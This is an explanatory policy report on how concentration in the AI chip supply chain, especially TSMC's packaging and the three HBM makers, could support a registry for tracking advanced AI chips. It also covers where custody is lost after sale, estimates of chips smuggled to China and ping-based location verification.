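# Semiconductor supply-chain concentration as the basis for tracking advanced AI chips

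## How AI chips are made and which firms make them

An AI chip is a high-end data-center processor built to train or run AI models. The best-known kinds are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium chips. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research institute Epoch AI, these chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, every frontier AI product depends on them, and one company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them.

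Some governments restrict who may buy AI chips and so have an interest in knowing where they are, but no public ledger lists the chips or their owners. The closest substitute is a set of estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses company revenue, prices and press reports to estimate how many chips each designer has sold, and most of its ranges span a factor of about two. These estimates give a rough total but can't be used to track individual chips.

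Researchers who think AI chips can be counted tend to start at the factory, because every chip passes through a handful of firms on its way from design to data center. Those firms could record what they make and who buys it. The 2024 report *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* bases its proposal for a chip registry on this point.

### Design

Engineers at the design firm decide what the chip must do, draw a schematic of its circuits, turn the schematic into a physical layout and check that the layout will work. They rely on electronic design automation (EDA) software because there are billions of transistors to place, and they license ready-made blocks of circuitry from other firms. Designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer. The result is a set of files that the design firm sends to a factory, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the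 Institute for AI Policy and Strategy.

Nvidia has about 70% of the AI chip market, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026), though the article doesn't specify whether that means revenue, units or computing power. AMD sells competing GPUs. Most of the other big designers, such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, develop chips for their own data centers, usually with a design partner. Broadcom has worked with Google on seven generations of TPU, and Marvell has worked with Amazon and Microsoft. Together, Broadcom and Marvell hold roughly 95% of this co-design business.

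Broadcom ships a large number of AI chips that carry another company's name. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts its TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 at about 800,000 chips, or 2 million H100-equivalents. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI compares chips by their rated peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. More companies are also designing their own chips. By September 2026, Broadcom was shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

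### Lithography and fabrication

Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies own no chip factories. They send their chip designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The foundry starts with a wafer, a disc of very pure silicon about 300 mm across, and builds the circuits on it in layers. One machine deposits a thin film, and another coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then shines light through a patterned plate, the light dissolves the photoresist in that pattern, and an etching tool carves the same pattern into the film below. After the wafer is cleaned and polished, the next layer goes on top, and a chip may have dozens of layers.

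The wavelength of the light limits how fine the pattern can be. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light at 193 nanometers (nm), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light at 13.5 nm. Manufacturers call each generation of their process a "node" and give it a name such as 5 nm or 3 nm. Each node packs in about twice as many transistors as the one before. Node names are not consistent between firms, and Intel's 10 nm chips were comparable to 7 nm chips from its Taiwanese rival TSMC. Mass production at 5 nm requires EUV machines, which only the Dutch firm ASML sells. Khan, Mann and Peterson (2021), in *The Semiconductor Supply Chain*, valued the market for EUV machines at $3.1 billion in 2019 and listed no other maker. They listed ASML and Japan's Nikon as the makers of the next most advanced type of machine.

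TSMC buys many of ASML's machines and is by far the largest foundry. How large depends on what one measures, and people often mix the figures up:

- TSMC fabricates roughly 90% of the world's *most advanced* chips, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. For AI chips this is the figure that matters.
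- Its share of *all foundry revenue*, old nodes included, was 72.5% in the second quarter of 2026 in TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026), with Samsung at 5.9% and the Chinese foundry SMIC at 5.4%. Counterpoint Research's *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share* has TSMC at 73% for the same quarter.
- Zeng (2026), in *Foundry 2.0*, forecasts only 44% for 2026, because that market also takes in companies such as Intel that manufacture their own designs.

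None of these is a share of all chips, since memory chips come from other companies altogether.

TSMC makes the overwhelming majority of AI chips in large-scale use. Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft all depend on it, so a company that designs its own chip to avoid relying on Nvidia still competes with Nvidia for TSMC's capacity. Intel and Samsung can also make frontier chips. Both had 2 nm products on sale in early 2026, before TSMC did, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). Tesla has a $16.5 billion deal with Samsung to make its AI6 chip.

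### Memory and packaging

The finished wafer holds a grid of dies, each a single piece of patterned silicon. A processor die has far too little memory to work as an AI chip by itself. AI models move enormous amounts of data in and out of memory while they run, so designers surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is made of ordinary memory dies stacked on top of one another.

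Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue, Samsung 33% and Micron 18%, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026); the shares sum to 101% because of rounding. Samsung may since have overtaken SK Hynix. The investment bank Bernstein used Korean export statistics to estimate third-quarter HBM revenue at $8.7 billion for Samsung and $7.6 billion for SK Hynix (권, 2026, *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*). The firms' order matters little for counting chips as long as the same three make the memory.

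Advanced packaging joins the processor dies and the HBM into one working chip. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), places the dies and memory stacks side by side on a thin base with very fine wiring, so data travels only a few millimeters. CNAS finds that nearly every major AI chip uses CoWoS, and TSMC controls essentially all CoWoS capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has secured about 60% of that capacity, Broadcom 15% and AMD 11%. These shares don't translate directly into shares of chips sold, because larger chips take up more of a wafer.

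An AI chip is first complete after this step, which a single company performs for almost all AI chips.

### Servers and data centers

More firms are involved in the next steps. Server makers mount the chips on boards and assemble the boards into racks with ordinary processors, networking and cooling. Taiwanese manufacturers such as Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron do much of this work, and brands such as Dell and Supermicro sell finished servers. None of these firms dominates its step nearly as much as TSMC does, and resellers and cloud companies may stand between the server maker and the final user.

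Ownership of AI chips is also concentrated, though much less than production. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Of the AI computing power sold since 2022, 72% has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including Chinese-made chips, according to Epoch AI.

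### The 2021 map of chokepoints

Much of the current discussion of chokepoints goes back to a study by Khan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They wanted to know which countries could make what, and where the United States and its allies could withhold something China needed, rather than how to count chips.

One study divided the industry into segments and estimated how much each added to the industry's total value. It then estimated each country's share of each segment, mostly with 2019 data, and averaged those shares, weighting each segment by the value it added. Chip design, for example, added 29.8% of the value, and American firms had 47% of design, so design alone gave the United States about 14 percentage points. Across all segments, the United States contributed 39% of the value, its allies (South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and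 Europe) 53%, and China 6%.

Besides calculating value shares, the researchers rated China's abilities in dozens of products, from high down to minimal or none. They called a product a *chokepoint* if China rated low or worse in it, advanced chipmaking requires it, and only the United States and its allies produce it. Lithography machines, above all EUV machines, topped the list. The ratings were the researchers' own judgments, but they are a better guide to leverage than the value shares. EDA software, for example, added just 1.5% of the industry's value, but American firms accounted for 96% of that, and chip designers can't work without the software.

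Khan and colleagues' map of the supply chain is still accurate on ASML and TSMC, but less so on memory and packaging. They thought memory chip design was unlikely to remain a major chokepoint for China, because memory is easier to make than processors and producers compete mostly on price. That looks reasonable for ordinary memory, where the Chinese firm CXMT had reached 10% of world revenue by the second quarter of 2026, but Counterpoint Research's figures for high-bandwidth memory (HBM) still include no Chinese company. They also described packaging as labor-intensive work with the lowest barriers to entry, and as one of China's strengths. They noticed that packaging was starting to limit chip performance, but a reader in 2021 wouldn't have guessed that one firm's packaging lines would become a bottleneck for the whole AI industry.

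### Why there are so few firms

ASML began work on EUV in the 1990s, but the first phones with EUV-made chips did not go on sale until 2019. The machine produces its light by hitting droplets of molten tin with a laser. Air absorbs this light, so the machine has to run in a vacuum, and it steers the beam with mirrors. Each machine has about 100,000 parts. Intel, Samsung and TSMC all invested in ASML to fund the research, so the customers a rival would have needed had already backed ASML.

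High costs also keep newcomers out of the foundry business. TSMC plans to spend $165 billion on its Arizona site, which is to have six factories, and up to $56 billion on equipment and buildings worldwide in 2026. A new factory takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and costs rise steeply from one node to the next. The leader can pay for the next node with income from full factories, while a challenger has to spend first and hope that designers will trust it with a chip they've worked on for a year or more.

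Downturns have reduced the number of memory-chip makers. Demand changes quickly but factories take a long time to build, so the industry has repeatedly built too much capacity and then seen prices collapse. CNAS counts more than 20 significant producers in the 1990s and three main ones today. Because of this history, the remaining producers expand cautiously, even though AI companies are urgently seeking more supply.

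Making advanced chips also takes know-how. IAPS's *Introduction to AI chip making in China* distinguishes the knowledge that a firm can license, reverse-engineer or steal from the knowledge held by experienced staff. The second kind shows up in the yield, the percentage of dies on a wafer that work. Samsung has the money, the EUV machines and decades of experience, but in 2026 it was still struggling to raise its yields at 2 nm and had 6 or 7% of the foundry market. If Samsung finds it this hard to catch up, a new entrant with a full set of machines shouldn't expect to do so in a few years.

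### Few firms or few countries

CSET identifies chokepoints by country. Advanced deposition tools, which lay down thin films, count as a chokepoint even though several American, Japanese and Dutch firms compete to sell them, because none of those firms is Chinese. That is enough for export controls, provided the allied governments agree on them.

A registry of AI chips needs production to be concentrated in a few firms, because recording each chip is far easier with one packaging company than with thirty. It also needs a government with the authority to make those firms share their records. TSMC could keep a perfect list of every chip it packages and refuse to show it to anyone unless a government with power over TSMC required it to. Only particular states have this kind of power over a given firm. The United States, despite its influence, needed the Dutch government to stop ASML from sending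 EUV machines to China.

Concentration by firm and concentration by country can move in different directions. In design, the number of firms is growing as Google, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI bring out their own chips, but nearly all the important designers outside China are American, so American law reaches about as far as before. In fabrication, TSMC still dominates, but its factories are spreading to more countries. Khan and colleagues assigned market shares by the location of a firm's headquarters, a method that counts TSMC's Arizona output as Taiwanese. A factory's location hardly matters for a registry, since chips from Arizona and Taiwan would both appear in TSMC's records. But it matters a good deal to a government that wants to inspect the factory, because the Arizona site is under American law and the Taiwanese ones aren't.

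## How a registry would count chips and follow them

AI developers need data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". A government could try to oversee advanced AI by regulating any of these. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that compute is the easiest to govern because of three properties of chips and the concentrated supply chain that strengthens all three.

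### Why chips are easier to govern than software

Compute is *detectable* because training a large model takes thousands of AI chips, usually in one place, which makes them hard to hide. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling, so its owner needs a large building, a power connection and permits.

Compute is also *excludable*. Whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it, and a chip that is busy with one person's work can't do someone else's at the same time. Algorithms are different, because anyone can easily copy one once it is published. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

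Finally, compute is *quantifiable*. People can count chips, and engineers can measure each chip model's speed, memory capacity and bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure for the talent of a research team.

Sastry and colleagues say that supply-chain concentration makes chips easier to detect, withhold from particular buyers, and count. They support this mostly with market shares, but the reasons are easy to see. A regulator with access to TSMC's packaging records would learn about new chips before they were dispersed around the world. A government that wants to keep chips from a certain buyer has to instruct only a few sellers. And the total is easier to calculate from a few companies' records.

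Searching for AI data centers from the outside can miss some of them. An owner could put one underground or inside another industrial site, and most large data centers hold ordinary servers, which makes them look much the same from a satellite as those with AI chips. Counting chips at the factory would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on finding the building.

### The registry proposal

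The proposal takes up only a few paragraphs of a long report. Sastry and colleagues describe many of their policy ideas as sketches and disagree among themselves about which are desirable. For the audited ledger they cite two works from 2023, one by Shavit and one by Fist and Grunewald. In outline, an international registry would work like this:

1. During production, the manufacturer adds a unique physical identifier to each chip.
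2. The manufacturer enters the identifier and the chip's first owner in a ledger.
3. Whenever the chip changes hands, the seller or reseller reports the transfer.
4. Buyers, especially the big cloud companies, keep track of the chips they hold, which gives each chip an unbroken chain of custody.
5. Auditors compare the ledger with the actual chips. If they find diversion, meaning that a chip has gone to a holder or country other than the declared one, they use the ledger to work out who is liable.

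Liability gives companies a reason to keep the ledger accurate. Suppose a reseller sells 500 chips to a buyer with no track record. If the reseller stays liable until the ledger shows a new owner, it will want to report the sale, and it will probably want to know more about the buyer first. This works only if the penalty is large compared with the profit and the reseller still exists when it is audited.

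Identifying each chip reliably is still an open engineering problem. A printed serial number is cheap, but a smuggler can grind it off or copy it onto another chip. Sastry and colleagues mention the "physically unclonable function" as one preliminary idea. It uses tiny random differences between chips from the same production line as an electrical fingerprint for each chip. They don't know whether manufacturers could add such an identifier cheaply and without harming the chip. A less costly alternative is to visit the last reported owner and check that the chips are still there.

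A registry would miss chips that their maker never registered. Sastry and colleagues call these "ghost chips", after "ghost guns", privately made firearms without serial numbers. They argue that a secret factory could not make ghost chips anywhere near the state of the art, because advanced chips are so difficult to manufacture. Samsung's trouble with yields suggests that they are right about the best chips, but it is weaker evidence about less advanced ones.

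A known factory could also leave some of its output off the ledger. They think this is unlikely in practice but give little evidence. They suggest ways to catch it, such as instruments on the production line and checks for undeclared purchases of chipmaking materials.

The registry would also start with a large backlog, because owners would have to register chips sold before it opened. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation, not counting sales to China. But the backlog would soon shrink as a share of all the computing power sold. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth is steady, the total computing power sold to date grows at the same rate,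 and chips sold before the registry opened would make up 40% of it after one year (1 divided by 2.5) and 16% after two.

### Where to count

"During production" could mean at the foundry, at the memory makers or on TSMC's packaging lines.

Wafers are a poor place to start counting because AI chips are a small part of what advanced foundries make. Epoch AI estimated in March 2026 that the four largest designers (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced logic dies. Using a later methodology, Epoch AI revised the shares to about 87% of CoWoS, 90% of HBM by value and 10% of advanced logic. Apple probably used more wafers from TSMC's 3 nm family than all four AI chip designers together.

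TSMC knows which design is on each wafer and could report only the AI ones, but a regulator would then have to trust TSMC's labels. A mislabeled batch would be easy to miss among millions of wafers for phones and laptops. Wafer counts also don't show how many working chips were made. Epoch AI puts typical die yields at advanced nodes at 50 to 85%, so two factories that start the same number of wafers can produce very different numbers of working dies.

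Packaging is the better step for counting chips. One company does nearly all of it, most of the output is AI chips, and few chips fail afterwards. It is also where the chip becomes a single object that can carry one identifying number. The count depends on the unit. Huang's slide listed 6 million Blackwell GPUs rather than 3 million because Nvidia had begun to count the two dies in each package separately. A registry would have to settle on one unit, and the finished package is the natural choice.

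A registry that starts counting at the first sale, when there is an invoice, would miss unsold chips, which can sit in a warehouse for a long time. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses in its model, Nvidia had around 700,000 H200s in stock at the end of 2025. Epoch AI also estimates that new American export rules in April 2025 left Nvidia with 600,000 to 700,000 H20s, a chip made for the Chinese market, that it could no longer sell there. Missing such chips is worrying because smugglers would want to buy unsold stock made for a blocked market.

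The regulator can check the packaging count against shipments of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Three other companies make HBM, each AI chip design uses a fixed number of stacks, and AI chips use most of the supply. If the memory makers ship many more stacks than the registered chips contain, someone has to explain where the rest went.

### A worked example

In an example with invented figures, the memory makers ship 8.4 million stacks of HBM over one year. TSMC registers one million finished chips, each with eight stacks, and records some other stacks as scrap. Each company reports the same inventory at the end of the year as at the start.

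| | Stacks of HBM |
|---|---|
| Shipped by the memory makers | 8,400,000 |
| Inside one million registered chips | 8,000,000 |
| Recorded as scrap | 160,000 |
| Change in inventories | 0 |
| Left over | 240,000 |

At eight stacks per chip, the leftover memory would be enough for 30,000 chips. Somebody could have packaged that many and kept them off the ledger, or a buyer could have sent the stacks to a packaging plant outside the registry. There are also several ordinary explanations.

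Scrap is the most obvious explanation for the gap of 30,000 chips. When packaging fails, the memory already attached to the chip is lost too. The 160,000 stacks recorded as scrap correspond to 20,000 failed packages, a success rate of about 98%. If 50,000 packages had failed, the success rate would be about 95% and there would be no gap. Both rates are ordinary, since Epoch AI assumes 95 to 99% for the mature version of CoWoS. An auditor who has only the totals can't tell whether the chips are missing or were scrapped without being recorded.

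At this rate the memory makers ship about 160,000 stacks a week, so the gap is only a week and a half of deliveries. It could also arise if companies close their books on different dates or somebody miscounts the stock in a warehouse. Engineers use up some stacks in tests, and a mid-year design change could alter the number of stacks per chip.

Even small counting errors are a problem at this scale. A 1% error in the count of finished chips is 10,000 chips, or half of the 20,000-chip cluster described above. A 1% error in the memory makers' shipments is 84,000 stacks, enough for another 10,500 chips. Real production runs to several million chips a year, so the same percentage error would leave even more chips unaccounted for.

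This kind of comparison mainly helps auditors decide where to look. They would then weigh the scrap, recount the warehouse and ask to see particular chips by their identifiers. The registry therefore needs both the totals and the individual identifiers.

Even outsiders can see a big enough gap. Epoch AI found that 36% of the HBM supplied in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion, did not go to the four big designers. This fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling memory before American export controls took effect at the end of December. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Samsung exported about 7 million stacks to Chinese companies in that month alone. The unexplained share fell to 15% in the following quarter. Nobody tried very hard to hide these purchases, which were about thirty times the gap in the invented example.

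### How far outsiders get without a registry

Epoch AI's datasets are a useful benchmark because they show what careful analysts can learn from public information alone. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) describes the method for Nvidia. Epoch takes the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing, uses its comments to investors to split that revenue between chip models, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. It gives every uncertain input a range and runs the calculation many times with random draws from those ranges. This produces a median and a range that should contain the true figure 90% of the time.

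Counting other companies' chips requires other methods. For Google's TPUs, You and colleagues started with Broadcom's revenue, estimated Google's share of it, and estimated a chip's price from the cost of its parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. Amazon discloses even less, so they used satellite data and the company's own statements to estimate that two large data center sites held about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips. They guessed that this was around half of the total and gave a plausible range of 2 to 3 million. For Huawei, they relied on other analysts, whose estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 to about 800,000 chips.

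Huang's disclosure made it possible to test the Nvidia model. You et al. had estimated 4.3 million Hopper chips, compared with the 4 million Huang disclosed, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, compared with his 3 million. That is impressive for outsiders, but the Blackwell estimate is 460,000 chips too low. The Hopper result is also a weaker test than it looks, because when they fixed a bug in their code, the estimate rose above Nvidia's figure, and they raised their price assumptions slightly to bring it back down.

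The estimates can also change a lot when the assumptions change. In January 2026, You and colleagues revised their assumption about how quickly Google switches from one TPU generation to the next, which raised the estimated number of TPUs by only 5% but their estimated computing power by 36%. For the first quarter of 2026, Epoch AI projected 441,000 TPUs, with a 90% range of 261,000 to 628,000.

Epoch AI estimates who owns the chips by combining sales data with company disclosures and press reports of large purchases. This identifies the five largest American owners fairly clearly, but Epoch AI lists a significant minority of the world's AI computing power under "Other". The ownership data don't cover where the chips are, and they leave out smuggled chips. Sales can also appear in the figures well before the final customer has the chip, because Nvidia may book a sale when a server maker takes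 delivery.

A registry of chip owners would not show who uses the chips. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, but cloud companies such as Microsoft and Oracle owned most of them. Sastry and colleagues suggest a separate rule that would require cloud companies to know who their customers are and report very large computing jobs.

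Customs records are the main public evidence of which countries the chips end up in. In October 2026 Epoch AI began publishing estimates based on them, including the American and Chinese shares in the previous section. But trade data on chips can be very misleading. The United States probably uses about a quarter of the world's chips, yet it reports only $40 billion of chip imports, or 3% of the world total, according to *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Many chips presumably arrive inside finished computers and phones, which customs officers don't record as chips.

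Even the best outside estimates can be off by hundreds of thousands of chips. A registry would have to be much more accurate to be worth the trouble.

### Privacy, commercial secrets and abuse

A more accurate count would also be more dangerous if misused. Sastry and colleagues say that before setting up a registry, governments would have to work out whose privacy it would invade, how a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse it, and whether it could leave out small users.

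The privacy risk to individuals looks small as long as the registry covers only AI chips, because hardly anyone keeps one at home. Sastry and colleagues estimate that in 2022 AI chips were less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. They also note that governments already track many private transactions. American businesses, for example, must tell the tax authority about cash payments of more than $10,000.

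Commercial secrecy is a harder problem. The ledger would show how many chips each company had bought and when, figures that Google and Amazon don't publish and Epoch AI can only estimate. A rival could use them to guess how large a model a company was about to train, and a foreign government could use them to locate a country's AI capacity. Sastry and colleagues warn that reports on computing power would be an attractive target for spies, and that secrets could also leak when staff move between the regulator and the companies it oversees.

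A registry also raises concerns about concentrated power. The ledger itself only records who has which chips, but a government that knows the owner of every AI chip could much more easily take chips away from a critic or competitor. Large companies might also try to skew the rules in their favor.

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards for governing compute in general:

- Leave out small-scale AI computing and chips that aren't for AI.
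- Collect as little sensitive information as possible, send it over secure channels and limit who can see it.
- Keep controls on compute for risks so severe that punishment after the event would come too late.
- Review the rules at least once a year, because a threshold that makes sense now may soon catch too many chips or too few.
- Put legal limits on what regulators can ask for and do, with judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and public reports.

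A registry would need to apply the first safeguard carefully. If small buyers were exempt, a smuggler could buy through many of them. Exempting whole types of chips, such as gaming cards, would be safer, though Sastry and colleagues think a determined developer might one day link many gaming cards together to train a model.

The registry has to record who holds each chip, because an auditor needs to know that to inspect it. It could leave out what the chip cost and what its owner is computing, which the auditor doesn't need to know. For some rules, Sastry and colleagues hope that new technology could let a regulator learn only whether a company has complied. Inspectors of nuclear warheads have worked with a similar idea, but it would help less with a registry that has to identify chip holders.

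Legal safeguards are easiest to provide within one country, where a company can take the regulator to court. An international registry would need some equivalent that companies and governments trust. Otherwise a Chinese or European cloud company would have little reason to hand over its purchase records to a body it thinks Washington controls.

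## Where custody is lost after chips leave the factory

When an AI chip leaves TSMC's packaging line, TSMC and the designer that ordered it both know what it is and where it is going next, but many more companies may handle it over the following months. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Jacob Feldgoise, who had just published a CSET study of the problem with Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. Feldgoise said that designers often don't sell to the final user. A chip may go through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller first, and it could be diverted at each sale. Most of the chips that American designers sell abroad are also made outside the United States, which makes it harder for American investigators to notice a diversion or step in.

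### Who holds the records

Each handover normally leaves some paperwork, but different people have it.

| Handover | Usual records | Who holds them |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC to the designer | Production and shipping records | TSMC and the designer |
| Designer to server maker | Invoices and serial numbers | The two companies |
| Server maker to distributor or reseller | Invoices, customs declarations, export licenses where the law requires them | The two companies and the governments on each side of the border |
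| Reseller to cloud company or other owner | Invoices, import declarations, the owner's inventory | The two companies and local customs |
| Owner to remote customer | Rental contracts, account details, usage logs | The cloud company |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export controls, has to piece together where chips have gone using trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own admissions and visits to buyers abroad. This catches some smugglers. But Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS has no reliable way to know where chips end up after the first export.

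BIS also has a small enforcement budget for the job. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) compares that budget, about $55 million a year, with the likely profits from just three reported smuggling cases, about $140 million. CNAS proposed that BIS use its existing powers to require a notice whenever someone exports a controlled chip, re-exports it or transfers its ownership. These notices would serve as the transfer reports of a chip registry, but they would cover only controlled chips and go to only one government.

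Trade statistics suggest what a shared ledger might reveal. China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. The gap may point to concealment by exporters. Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so an importer there has little reason to hide a server from Chinese customs, but the exporter may have good reason to hide the destination from Malaysia.

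But the missing $3.2 billion isn't a measure of smuggling. Import statistics often record the country where a product was made, while export statistics often record the next known destination. A server that a Malaysian factory sells through Singapore could therefore appear as an import from Malaysia in China's figures and as an export to Singapore in Malaysia's. China and Malaysia may also classify or value the same machine differently, and many servers contain no restricted chips.

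With a shared ledger, officials could match individual chips instead of arguing about totals. They could check whether the chips in a server that arrived in China had a recorded, lawful transfer. But China would have to share its half of the data, and it has no obvious reason to help the United States enforce controls aimed at it. Without China's data, the ledger could only show that certain chips were no longer where their last owner had declared them.

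### Where the known diversions happened

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. They add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of that computing power.

The largest case involves the sale from a server maker to its customer. American prosecutors allege that Supermicro employees diverted $2.5 billion of servers with Nvidia chips through another company, which sent them on to China. According to the indictment, this buyer couldn't have stored or used that many servers. Prosecutors specifically allege that $510 million worth reached China in April and May 2025, and Epoch AI assumes the true value of the servers that reached China is between $1.25 billion and $2.5 billion. Prosecutors also allege that the defendants used thousands of dummy servers to deceive inspectors,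 so an inspector who only counted machines could have missed the diversion and would have had to check the identity of the chips inside.

The other big case is Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs by November 2025, but that Nvidia's own count of the company's equipment was about 86,000. A registry would routinely compare recorded chips with chips on site in this way. The roughly 50,000 missing chips are not necessarily in China. Some could be in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't count, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none went to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in written testimony to the Senate (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia was still investigating.

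The other cases on the list range from six chips to about 10,000. The list may understate the importance of smaller dealers, because a $2.5 billion order is easier to notice than hundreds of small ones. *Wall Street Journal* reporters found more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips in 2024, many with dozens of chips to sell each month.

Very little of this trade shows up in public documents. For *Covert Compute*, a report for the research group C4ADS, Kondi (2026) searched Chinese procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million. Kondi also found 50 diverted shipments in Southeast Asian trade data for 2023 to 2025. They were worth about $13.4 million in total, about half a percent of the sum in the Supermicro indictment. Kondi counted only chips that were named in a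 document, and a customs form for a server doesn't have to list the chips inside.

### How many chips went to China

Most diverted chips have never appeared in a court case or a newspaper, so any estimate of the total depends on a guess about how many went unreported. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. The median is roughly a third of China's total AI computing power and 3% of the world's. At the upper end, smugglers would have supplied most of the AI computing power in China.

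Epoch AI reached these figures in two ways. One starts from the list of alleged diversions, discounts claims that may be false or exaggerated, and then scales up the total to account for undetected cases. The result depends most on the guessed detection rate. Epoch AI's median estimate, based partly on analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, is that investigators and journalists have found about 25% of diverted computing power. Its range is 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note.

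The estimated total depends heavily on the assumed detection rate. In a hypothetical case where known smuggling brought 150,000 H100-equivalents into China, a detection rate of 10% would imply a total of 1.5 million, and a rate of 80% would imply fewer than 190,000.

The other method starts with sellers inside China. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes between 38 and 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then adds chips that buyers brought in without going through this market. This gives a median estimate of 700,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 530,000 from the list of diversions.

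The two estimates are reassuringly similar, but they aren't fully independent, because both use several of the same cases and news stories. Epoch AI combines them by averaging random draws from each, which it acknowledges narrows the final range. Averaging works best when the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than 290,000 to 1.6 million.

CNAS had earlier estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. It modeled two channels: small orders through resellers and larger orders through cloud companies that served as fronts. Epoch AI's median for the whole period is almost five times as high, but most of that difference comes from comparing different things. CNAS counted chips for one year, while Epoch AI's headline figure measures computing power over two. For 2024 alone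 they are much closer, as Epoch AI's comparison of the medians and 90% ranges shows:

| Smuggled to China in 2024 | CNAS | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 136,000 (17,000 to 772,000) | 169,000 (66,000 to 440,000) |
| H100-equivalents | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) | 159,000 (64,000 to 419,000) |

The gap is wider in computing power because Epoch AI assumes that about 83% of the smuggled chips were H100s or H200s, compared with 67% in the CNAS model, and that fewer were older, slower A100s. Epoch AI's estimate for 2025 is much higher, at 480,000 H100-equivalents, partly because newer Blackwell chips had begun to reach China.

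The agreement on 2024 is weaker confirmation than it looks because the estimates are not independent. Epoch AI took its assumptions about vendors largely from CNAS, and ChinaTalk analyst Aqib Zakaria also started from the CNAS figure for a third estimate. If CNAS misjudged the Chinese market, all three could be wrong in the same direction. Smuggling on some scale is no longer in dispute, though. Huang told senators on December 3, 2026 that he believes smugglers are moving computers with Nvidia chips (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

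### Checking where a chip is

Location verification means any check that a chip is where the ledger lists it. It would let BIS find diversions without waiting for a tip. CNAS suggested making it a condition of export, so that owners outside the United States would have to prove periodically that their chips were not in China.

The CSET researchers compared five categories of method:

- physical inspections
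- mail-in inspections
- video inspections
- inventory management tools
- geolocation, which can use satellite positioning (GPS), the networks a chip connects to, or the time a signal takes to reach the chip and return

They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the timed signals, known as ping-based location verification, met all four criteria. The others weren't secure enough, and some also failed on accuracy or verifiability.

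Ping-based verification works because no signal can travel faster than light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip replies, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fiber cover about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away. Slow equipment or an indirect cable can make the chip appear farther away than it is, but nothing can make it appear closer, as long as the reply really comes from that chip. The chip therefore has to sign its reply with a secret key that nobody can copy.

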